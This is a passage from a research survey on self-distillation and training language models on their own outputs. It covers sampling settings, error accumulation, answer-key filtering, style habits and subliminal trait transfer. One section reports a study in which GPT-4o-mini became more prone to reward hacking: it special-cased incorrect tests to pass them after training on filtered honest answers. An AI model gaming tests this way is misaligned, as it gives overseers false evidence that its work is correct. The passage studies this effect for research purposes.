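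### Could sampling settings do the same without training?

Zhang and colleagues swept the sampling temperature of the untrained models to test whether altering the samples at test time would work as well as training on altered samples. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, pass@1 varied only between 41.3% and 43.5%, while the trained model scored 55.3%, 11.8 points above the best temperature setting.

The comparison between the original and trained versions is weaker for two of the six models. The original GPT-OSS-20B ran with no truncation, but the trained version ran with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. The original Llama ran at temperature 0.9, and the trained version ran at 0.7 with a top-k limit. Some of the gain in these two models could therefore come from the test settings. The reported margins over a tuned baseline cover only the four Qwen models.

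They also offer a proof that no single sampling setting can match the trained model. Temperature, top-k and top-p, applied in any order, keep some number of the highest-ranked tokens and raise their probabilities to the same power, which can't both flatten the forks and sharpen the locks.

However, the proof assumes that the program applies each operation only once. Suppose it applies them twice, first with the training settings and then with the test settings. The untrained model would then produce the same output as the trained model if training copied the altered distribution exactly, as the paper's analysis assumes. The paper considers a similar objection, in which the program truncates first and then raises the temperature. It replies that the untrained model's own probabilities would still decide which tokens survive, but this is equally true of the paper's training samples.

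Their toy simulation has the same gap. It has one fork followed by three locks, and they calculate the trained distribution directly from the altered settings. Its best success rate rises from 8.3% to 13.8%, but a two-pass program would achieve the same without any training. They don't report trying such a program on a real model. If it did worse there than the trained model, the rest of the gain would have to come from something other than exact copying, such as the network applying what it learned at one position to similar positions in other programs. Some of this must happen when there is only one sample per problem, because the model is usually trained on just one token at each position and never on the whole altered distribution.

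A further experiment varied the training temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 without truncation, using shorter training runs. If copying is exact, a model trained at temperature 1.5 and run at 0.8 should behave like the original at 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The scores followed this product fairly well, and a curve based on the product alone accounted for 75% of the variation, with a peak near 1.2. The experiment included training at temperature 1, where the theory predicts no change, but the paper doesn't discuss those runs separately. The best run with truncation reached 49.7%, higher than any run without it.

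### Training on gibberish

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-Instruct on its own outputs, sampled at temperature 2.0 with no truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code. One sample began with twelve lines of coherent Python and then broke down into a mixture of languages. The final training loss was 11.29, close to the 11.9 expected from guessing uniformly among 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen3's vocabulary. Even so, pass@1 rose from 42.4% to 48.1% after training, and pass@5 rose from 53.5% to 64.0%.

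The 48.1% score is the best of 100 combinations of checkpoint and test temperature, so luck probably inflates it somewhat. But 62 of the 100 combinations beat the original model, which luck alone would not easily explain. All the tests used truncation. At a test temperature of 1.3, the scores fell below the original model's.

This is good evidence that the method doesn't need mostly correct programs. Correct programs may still contribute, because about 37% of the outputs contained reasoning followed by a block of code. An experiment that trains only on failing programs tests this more directly, but it belongs with the work on running code.

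The result is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Without truncation, exact copying only changes the model's temperature, and Zhang and colleagues accept that test settings alone could then match it. The best combination had a test temperature of 0.9, so the original model should also have scored about 48% at a temperature of 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8 with the same truncation. But the original model never scored above 43.5% in their sweep. Either the sweep didn't include equivalent settings, or training on near-random text changed the model in some way that the formula doesn't capture.

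### Effects outside competitive programming

The training data contained only programming problems, so other abilities could have suffered. Zhang and colleagues tested five of the models on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), shell scripting (HumanEval), predicting a program's output (CruxEval) and general knowledge (MMLU):

| Model | AIME 2024 | Shell scripting | Program output | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
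| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.7 → 0.3 | 25.3 → 29.1 | 5.9 → 10.1 | 68.4 → 68.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61.3 → 55.0 | 47.5 → 31.7 | 77.6 → 77.6 | 70.6 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 85.0 → 84.3 | 41.1 → 38.6 | 39.5 → 49.6 | 68.7 → 68.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 77.3 → 78.9 | 51.3 → 50.6 | 82.9 → 81.1 | 80.2 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91.3 → 90.6 | 52.5 → 50.6 | 92.4 → 91.6 | 78.7 → 78.4 |

The two 30B models' scores changed by about two points at most, while the smaller models had both large gains and large losses. Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost 15.8 points on shell scripting but improved at competitive programming. Llama's mathematics score collapsed because the model often answered with a block of code and never gave the final number. Such answers suited the training prompts, but the model also gave them to questions where they were useless.

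### A similar recipe that made programming worse

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, mainly study whether a model can check its own answers, but they also trained Qwen3-4B on its own unchecked answers. Its programming scores fell on all three test sets, from 70.6% to 68.7% on LiveCodeBench v2, from 45.1% to 43.0% on v5, and from 37.5% to 36.4% on v6. But its mathematics score on AIME 2026 rose from 59.3% to 62.3%, and its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 50.8% to 56.1%.

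The programming result seems to contradict simple self-distillation, but the experiments differ in almost every setting:

| | Zhang and colleagues, instruct model | Zhang and colleagues, thinking model | Lee and Liang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | Qwen3-4B |
| Coding prompts | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | 9,168 |
| Temperature | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
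| Top-p | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.00002 |
| Steps × batch size | 2,500 × 32 | 300 × 32 | 4,000 × 64 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 34.0 → 41.5 | 54.5 → 57.8 | 37.5 → 36.4 |

The versions of LiveCodeBench v6 cover slightly different months, so only the changes are comparable across columns. The prompts also differ. Lee and Liang's include code golf, which means writing the shortest possible program, a skill that LiveCodeBench doesn't test.

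Temperature may be part of the explanation, since 0.8 sharpens the token probabilities and 1.1 or 1.6 flattens them. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics and science runs also used 0.8 and improved. Long and colleagues' unfiltered rounds, described earlier, also raised programming pass@1 with exactly these sampling settings.

Heavier training could also have caused the loss. Compared with the thinking model in the table, the Lee and Liang recipe uses four times the learning rate and processes 256,000 examples instead of 9,600. If each prompt had one answer, their model would have gone through the coding set about 28 times. The same number of steps would repeat the mathematics set, which had 53,125 prompts, only about five times. Repeating a small set of samples pushes the model to fit their random quirks, which is another form of the finite-sample problem. But Lee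 and Liang chose the checkpoint by its validation score, which limits the damage from training too long.

Lee and Liang also filtered the data somewhat, removing answers with unfinished reasoning or no final answer. In mathematics, this may have taught the model to finish within the length limit, which would improve its score without improving its reasoning. In programming, a complete answer can still fail, and the data didn't mark which programs worked. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) used a much stricter filter, training only on programs that launched cleanly.

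### How errors accumulate in addition

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, tracked errors across training rounds on tasks with known answers. They first trained small networks of 14 million parameters on correct sums. In each later round, the network answered 50,000 sums one digit longer, and the researchers added its answers to the training data without correcting them. The original correct sums stayed in the training data throughout.

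The outcome depended on the order of the digits. In reverse addition, numbers start with the last digit, so each step needs only two digits and a carry. Without a filter, a network that began with sums of up to 16 digits reached 100 digits with nearly perfect accuracy. In the usual order, the first digit of the answer may depend on a carry that starts at the last digit. When training started from 10 digits in this order, accuracy deteriorated within a few rounds and then collapsed.

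The quality of one round's answers largely determined the next round's performance. Lee and colleagues compared the accuracy of the answers in the training data with the new network's accuracy on sums one digit longer, and in most cases the new network was less accurate. Its answers then became the next training data, a process Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. For example, if each round kept 95% of the previous round's accuracy, ten rounds would reduce accuracy from 100% to about 60%.

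The wrong answers were often too short because the networks dropped digits near the end, and the proportion of short answers among the errors grew over the rounds. In multiplication, where the networks wrote out their working, they left out whole steps. Training on such errors teaches the networks a consistent shortcut, which random errors do not. Lee and colleagues measured the difference by inserting artificial errors into the training data. Dropped digits and digits that were off by one did more harm than random numbers of the right length. The networks tolerated errors up to a threshold, which was higher in round 20 than in round 5.

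A network's accuracy on the 19-digit sums it had got wrong decreased over further rounds, which is direct evidence that training reinforced the errors. Networks could still go on to solve longer sums correctly, as if they had memorised the wrong answers as exceptions, so a network can improve overall despite a few entrenched mistakes. More self-written data made performance worse for networks that started with less than 98% accuracy on 11-digit sums, but had no clear effect on better networks.

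Two filters stopped the collapse without checking answers against a key. The length filter removed answers much shorter than the longest in the same batch. With it, accuracy in ordinary addition stayed above 98% up to 70 digits after 60 rounds. The voting filter kept an answer only if enough separately trained networks agreed on it. On 5-by-6-digit multiplication, the networks averaged 31% accuracy, but answers that at least four of the five agreed on were right 93.3% of the time. After seven rounds, accuracy on 6-by-6-digit multiplication was 13.7% without a filter and nearly perfect with both filters. With both, 9-by-9-digit multiplication was nearly perfect after 31 rounds.

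Both filters depend on features of the arithmetic task. One relies on longer sums needing longer answers, and the other relies on the networks making different enough mistakes for a vote to remove them. If all five networks had made the same mistake, the vote would have kept it. Voting also required the extra compute of training five networks.

### Does altered sampling explain the disagreement?

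One explanation for these conflicting results is that altered sampling provides a learning signal that unmodified samples lack. The mathematics, the small losses in OLMo-2 and the gains from training on gibberish all support this. But the signal can also push a model towards wrong answers. The addition networks always chose their most probable token, which is the most extreme form of sharpening. This worked when that token was nearly always right, as in reverse addition, and failed when the networks shared a systematic error. Altered sampling also did not prevent the loss on programming in Lee and Liang's experiment.

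The OLMo-2 and Apple experiments are also hard to compare because their tasks differed. The OLMo-2 models generated open-ended text and were tested on general benchmarks, while the Apple models generated solutions to problems like those in the test. A controlled test of the sampling settings would keep the model, prompts and training fixed. The temperature grid comes closest, but its scores also depended on the temperature at test time.

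Later work has not settled the matter. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) uses simple self-distillation as a comparison method on Qwen3.5-4B, with two attempts at each agentic coding task. In these tasks, the model works through several steps with tools. But the paper samples at temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0, where Zhang and colleagues' theory predicts no systematic gain, so the comparison can't show whether their original recipe works on such tasks.

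Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) retested a related method in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, and their results give some reason for caution. In this method, from Hübotter and colleagues, the teacher sees feedback from running the code. The original coding test reused the training problems and held back only half of each problem's test cases. On separate problems, the method lowered three models' scores by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same test results raised them by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points. The retest didn't include simple self-distillation, which is less exposed to this criticism because its prompts come from a different collection and its training text contains no checked solutions to memorise.

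How much training adds beyond a change of settings also varies between models. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised its score on a 200-problem sample of MATH500 from 50% to 70%. Lowering the temperature of another model gained only about one point. A study that tested a model like Qwen2.5-Math-7B at temperature 1 before training and at a lower temperature after could credit training with up to 20 points that came from the test settings.

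## Which habits of style and reasoning get reinforced?

As the derivative example showed, a filter that checks only final answers doesn't remove a pet phrase. It can also make the phrase more common. Suppose the phrase appears in a share s of a model's answers, and the filter accepts a fraction a of the answers with the phrase and a fraction b of those without it. The phrase's share of the training set is then

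s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

If the filter accepts answers with a phrase at the same rate as answers without it, the share of answers containing the phrase stays the same. If that share starts at 30%, and the filter accepts 60% of the answers with the phrase and 40% of the others, the share rises to 39%. If the model reproduces the new share exactly after each round and the acceptance rates don't change, the share reaches 76% after five rounds.

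Self-distillation may reinforce a phrase because it is more common on easy questions, which supply more of the accepted answers, even if the phrase doesn't help the model answer correctly. A limit on answer length can also reinforce brevity, because it removes long answers that never reach a conclusion and so makes the accepted ones shorter on average.

### Corrections that correct nothing

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to train Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and fix its own mistakes on MATH problems. They had the model attempt each problem twice, used an answer key to select pairs of attempts, and fine-tuned it on those pairs.

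| Training pairs | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus pairs with both attempts right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers matched with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
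| The same, plus pairs with both attempts right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

On its second attempt, the original model changed more correct answers to wrong ones than it corrected. Adding pairs in which both attempts were right prevented most of these errors, but also most or all of the corrections. In the last row, the second attempt never changed whether an answer was right. This is probably because a second attempt that repeats a correct first answer passes the filter, so the added pairs train the model to leave its answers unchanged.

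Kumar and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned models often left their text unchanged between attempts. Small edits could still do harm, as the second row shows. Their own method, SCoRe, used reinforcement learning with a bonus for progress between attempts. It improved the net effect of the second attempt by 15.6 points over the original model.

### Correct answers without doubt

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, badly damaged a model by training it only on its own correct answers. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, normally produces long reasoning that often expresses doubt. They first gave it 100 mathematics problems that it solved between one and four times in eight attempts, and varied how much help the prompt contained. They then counted how often it used ten words that usually signal doubt: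 wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, actually, alternatively, seems, might, likely and check.

| Help in the prompt | Correct | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per answer | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer the model wrote with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
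| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Most of the fall in words of doubt comes from the shorter answers, but their rate per 1,000 tokens also fell by two thirds.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned one version of the model on 800 correct answers written without help, and another on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view. Neither version had help at test time.

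| Test | Original model | Trained on answers written without help | Trained on answers written with the solution in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME25 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC23 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

Every example in both training sets would pass a check against an answer key. Kim and colleagues argue that answers written with the solution in view are confident because they rely on information the model won't have later. A model trained to imitate them stops re-examining its reasoning on problems where it still needs to.

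However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expressing less doubt. The helped answers were about 2,000 tokens long and the others about 12,000, so the model that lost accuracy also learned to do much less work before answering. It might have lost accuracy even if its short answers had often expressed doubt.

### Does removing doubt cause the damage?

The same thing happened when the student wrote the answers itself. Kim and colleagues tested SDPO, Hübotter and colleagues' method, in which a teacher with privileged context scores the student's own attempts. They compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards attempts that do better than others at the same problem. GRPO raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's AIME24 score from 54.7% to 56.0%. When the teacher saw the full solution, SDPO lowered the score by about 40%. Hiding the solution's reasoning made the drop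 smaller but didn't eliminate it. The drop was about 46% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12% for Qwen3-8B, both in thinking mode.

The SDPO model missed one of the two conditions in an AIME24 problem. The task was to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the row numbers add up to 999 and the column numbers to 99. The model worked out from the row condition that the two digits in each column must add up to 9, then multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. The GRPO model also used the column condition, checked its result several times and got the correct answer, 45.

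Kim and colleagues tested whether suppressing doubt causes the loss by penalising the ten words directly during GRPO training. GRPO gives better attempts a positive "advantage", which makes their tokens more likely. The researchers capped the advantage at −0.5 wherever one of the ten words appeared, which made those words less likely even in a correct answer. The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell, though less than under SDPO.

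This is better evidence than the fine-tuning comparison, because the reward for correct answers stayed in place. But the penalty may also have disrupted the text around those words, and "check" and "likely" can be part of the mathematics. A run that penalised ten equally common neutral words would help separate these explanations.

The feedback loop in SDPO is more directly relevant to repeated self-distillation. Its teacher usually moves 5% of the way toward the student at each update. Kim and colleagues found that this moving teacher shortened answers faster and lowered scores more than a frozen one did. As the student becomes more confident, so does the teacher, which then trains the student to be even more confident. A lower learning rate only delayed the decline. Asking the teacher to express more uncertainty raised its words of doubt from 8.8 to 31.4 per answer but didn't prevent the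 decline.

### Why shorter reasoning sometimes helps

SDPO had earlier improved results in chemistry while making answers shorter. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between these results and those in mathematics to how varied the problems were. The chemistry collection has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and Hübotter and colleagues tested programming on the same 131 problems they used for training. The mathematics runs used 14,000 varied problems for training and different ones for testing.

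Varying the number of mathematics problems used in training gave some support to this explanation. With 128 or fewer, SDPO quickly raised the training score while making answers up to eight times shorter, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO. On unseen problems, SDPO did the most harm when the training set was smallest. Checking its work seems to help a model much less on familiar problems than on new ones, so a test that resembles the training set can hide the harm.

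Other researchers have reported good results from privileged context. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, gave the teacher an expert demonstration and found that the student learned new skills with less forgetting than under ordinary fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues reported gains in mathematics, but their teacher used thinking mode and their student didn't, so the teacher could encourage longer reasoning. When Kim and colleagues tried this set-up on Qwen3-1.7B, the score rose at first and then steadily declined.

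### Where the goblins came from

Habits of style can also build up across generations of a commercial model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI later traced many of the mentions to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins were nearly 80 times as common per response there as elsewhere.

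The habit of using creature words began to grow because OpenAI trained the Nerdy personality with a reward for playful style. An audit compared answers to the same problems with and without these words, and the answers with them scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy style, but during training the words also became more common without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion.

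Reuse of model outputs probably made this worse. OpenAI describes a loop in which a rewarded habit appears in more of the model's answers, some of those answers become fine-tuning data, and the fine-tuned model shows the habit even more. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". GPT-5.5 also used these words more than GPT-5.4 did, although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality.

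The evidence that the faulty reward reinforced the habit is stronger than the evidence that reusing the model's outputs as fine-tuning data did. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much the fine-tuning data added, and GPT-5.5 started training before the company had found the cause, so the reward may also have affected that model directly. A clean test would train two copies of a model on data that differs only in whether it includes the creature examples.

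OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Choosing what to filter took some judgement, because "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A word filter works only if someone knows which words to remove. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through text that has no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment roughly as follows:

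1. Tell a model in its prompt that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the prompt about cats.
4. Ask the new model for its favourite animal.

The new model often chooses cats. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose teacher and student start from the same parameters and the teacher's have since changed by a small amount δ. On a given input, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where J is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and δ is

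η · δᵀJᵀJδ = η · |Jδ|²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, including lists of numbers, therefore tends to move the student in the teacher's direction, and whatever made the teacher love cats can come along with it.

Self-distillation always meets the condition of a shared starting model. But if the teacher is identical to the student, δ is zero and nothing changes on average, as with plain copying.

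Experiments support this. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained control students on numbers from the unaltered model, and these students did not acquire the preference. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the prompt about the animal shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When the teacher wrote its numbers under a neutral prompt, the student's shift was barely aligned with that direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction). Removing the shift from the teacher while it generated its numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer.

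The risk in self-distillation therefore comes from anything that makes the model behave differently when it writes the training text. A developer might ask for confident, concise answers and then leave that request out of the training prompts. The model could then learn other effects of the request, including some that no one can see in the text. The same could happen if a developer trains the original model on answers from a later version that has picked up new habits.

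A shared starting model makes transfer stronger but isn't strictly necessary. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with small Pythia models, 97% of students trained on numbers from a teacher based on the same model preferred the target animal more than any control student did. The median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student had different starting weights and saw their original training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

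Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's token probabilities instead of its sampled numbers. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* points out that transfer is less surprising in that case, because the student is trained on the teacher's whole distribution. That distribution can include animal names even where the text doesn't.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect matters much in practice. They attribute the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In one of their runs, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. When they removed the system prompt used during training, the figure fell to 12.9%. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues did find it in a small model.

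The traits in these experiments are mostly favourite animals, but habits of form can transfer too. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions transferred through unrelated data in seven of eight models. The shifts ranged from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* notes that researchers can't yet reliably predict which traits will transfer.

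### Honest programs with suspicious reasoning

Changing the prompt between generation and training can also do more visible harm. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with GPT-4o-mini on programming problems that each included an incorrect test. A program can pass such a test only by cheating, for instance by treating that one input as a special case. When the prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, 28% of its answers did so.

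The researchers drew ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and checked the resulting 146 training examples by hand. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the urging removed from the prompt. The trained model cheated more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Training on honest answers with the urging left in the prompt made it cheat less.

This is probably because the filter checked only the final programs, while the model also learned from the reasoning before them. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In one example, the program had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test wrongly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The reasoning included a possible workaround, but the final program was correct.

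The same examples also affected other models. GPT-4o cheated more after training on them, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. But every model cheated more when trained without the urging than with it. Subliminal transfer through sampled text is usually much weaker between different models, so the visible reasoning probably explains a good part of the effect.

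Readers raised several objections in the replies:

- The model that judged the answers might have missed some cheating. The post's author had found and removed two or three such cases by hand, and had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.
- Discarding dishonest answers might remove the problems where cheating comes most naturally. The remaining examples would then show a model that talks about cheating on problems where it was unlikely to cheat anyway. Drawing ten answers per problem reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.
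- Training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, would test the explanation directly. The author agreed that this would be valuable.

The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's frontier models cheat. The experiment is small and covers only one kind of task, but it shows that a filter can work perfectly and still leave the model more inclined to do what the filter was meant to prevent.

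### How to measure artefacts

The simplest measure is how often a phrase appears before and after training, both per answer and per 1,000 tokens. Rare phrases need large samples. A developer needs about 2,300 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% of answers at the usual 5% significance level.

Kim and colleagues compared the frequency of every English word that the original model used, because a list of phrases can't reveal a habit that no one has noticed. The average change across the whole vocabulary was less than one use per answer, while words expressing doubt fell by about 12 uses each after SDPO. Lists also miss paraphrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". All expressions of uncertainty, as counted by GPT-5.4, averaged 21.4 per answer in the original model, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO.

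Shorter answers could mean less padding or less checking, so length is hard to interpret without also measuring accuracy on unfamiliar problems. Kim and colleagues also found that the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities fell from 0.378 to 0.248 after SDPO, which means the model had become more certain and had not only changed its wording.

Researchers can measure variety by dividing the number of different two-word sequences by the total number of two-word sequences. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so researchers should compare samples of equal length. They should also pool many answers, because a phrase that appears once in every answer isn't repeated within any single one. To measure corrections, Kumar and colleagues used an edit-distance ratio, the number of changes between two attempts divided by the attempts' combined length.

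Blind comparison can detect changes that don't show up in these counts. Judges see the earlier and new models' answers to the same prompt, unlabeled and in random order. If both answers are correct, the choice depends mostly on style and clarity. With 200 pairs, a 57% preference for one model is about two standard errors from an even split, so smaller differences could easily be chance. Language models can do the judging cheaply, but they may prefer text that resembles their own. Judges should also see several answers from each model together, because a habit such as mentioning goblins can be charming in one answer and become annoying only when repeated.

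## How does keeping only correct answers change what is learned?

Training a model on its own unfiltered samples at temperature 1 doesn't change the model on average, because nothing in the samples distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Keeping only samples whose final answers match an answer key adds that distinction and can make the model much more accurate. But the model learns nothing directly from questions it never gets right, and the filter also keeps bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer.

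### What the filter adds

Let r(x, y) be 1 if the filter accepts answer y to question x, and 0 otherwise. The acceptance rate for that question is a(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) r(x, y), and the accepted samples follow the distribution

q(y|x) = p(y|x) r(x, y) / a(x)

In the earlier two-answer example, the right answer has a probability of 30%. So a(x) is 0.3, and the right answer makes up all of the training data instead of 30% of it. The first training step then moves the parameters in the direction

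Σ_y q(y|x) ∇ log p(y|x) = (1/a(x)) Σ_y r(x, y) ∇p(y|x) = ∇a(x)/a(x) = ∇ log a(x)

The step therefore raises the probability of an accepted answer. Without a filter, a(x) is always 1, so under the same assumptions this gradient is zero, as derived earlier.

The KL divergence between the accepted samples and the model's own distribution is log(1/a(x)), which measures how much information the answer key contributes. It is 1.7 bits for a question the model gets right 30% of the time, and 0.15 bits for one it gets right 90% of the time. Filtering does not change the relative probabilities of the accepted answers. If a clumsy correct solution is three times as likely as an elegant one before filtering, it still is afterward. The drift and sharpening described earlier can still narrow the range of correct solutions.

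How much each question counts in training depends on how the developer assembles the data. If the developer pools all accepted samples, a question the model solves 90% of the time contributes nine times as many examples as one it solves 10% of the time. The gradient is then that of average accuracy, the sum of ∇a(x) over questions, where a(x) is the model's accuracy on question x. If every solved question gets the same number of examples, the sum is over ∇ log a(x) instead, which gives hard questions more weight. Many developers compromise by capping the number of examples per question.

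### From STaR to repeated rounds

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of filter to teach GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, to reason before answering. In each round, GPT-J received about ten worked examples and wrote reasoning and an answer for each training question. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model, not the latest one, on the outputs that passed the filter. They repeated the rounds until accuracy stopped rising.

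On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J scored 36.6% when it was only shown worked examples and 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers without reasoning. It scored 68.8% after the filtered rounds, although they used only about 70% of the training questions.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws many answers per question instead of one. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Each model then generated 100 solutions per training question at temperature 0.7. The researchers removed solutions with wrong answers or wrong arithmetic, kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, and fine-tuned the pre-trained model on these and the human solutions.

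| Model | Human solutions only | With its own correct solutions added | Correct solutions per 100 | Distinct correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model gained nothing, even though it produced the most correct solutions. Yuan and colleagues explain that it had overfitted the training questions and kept writing the same few solutions. The information measure is consistent with this, since a question with an 89% acceptance rate contributes only 0.17 bits, compared with 0.91 bits at 53%. Keeping duplicate solutions for the other models made training much longer and gave similar or slightly worse results, so the number of different solutions appears to matter more than the number of samples.

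*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied a repeated version, called ReST-EM, to Google's PaLM 2 models. It derives the filtered distribution above as one half of expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating which outputs are good and refitting the model to them. Each round sampled 32 solutions per MATH problem, kept at most ten correct ones, and restarted fine-tuning from the original model to limit drift. Accuracy on MATH rose by about six points for both a small and a large PaLM 2 model.

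On MATH, running more rounds helped more than sampling more solutions in a single round. The large model reached 40.3% after one round with three times as many solutions per problem, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. On APPS, a smaller set of programming problems, the second round lowered test accuracy. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily on both datasets, which suggests that the model was increasingly learning those particular problems.

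None of these comparisons separates the filter from the effect of training on the model's own text. Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, come closer. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, on 2,000 GSM8K solutions from different sources:

| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@20 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.9% | 76.0% |
| Its own solutions, unfiltered | 45.1% | 71.6% |
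| Human-written solutions | 45.5% | 83.0% |
| Its own correct solutions, round 1 | 52.5% | 83.0% |
| Round 2 | 56.0% | 83.0% |
| Round 3 | 56.9% | 83.2% |
| Round 4 | 57.6% | 83.2% |

Unfiltered training raised pass@1 and lowered pass@20, as would be expected from sharpening. With the same amount of data, filtering added another 7.4 points to pass@1 and turned the loss in pass@20 into a gain. Later rounds raised pass@1 by less and less and barely changed pass@20.

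The human solutions were also correct but raised pass@1 much less than the model's own. Singh and colleagues found a similar advantage for the model's own solutions on MATH when they trained on one solution per question for the same 5,000 or so questions. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself. Costello and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the required format exactly, so some of the gain probably came from learning to present answers properly. Learning the format could also explain part of the jump from 78.6% to 91.5% that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model made in one round.

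### Hard questions drop out

If each sample has a probability a of passing the filter, the chance that at least one of n samples passes is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ:

| Chance that one sample is correct | 1 sample | 10 samples | 32 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 97% | over 99.9% |
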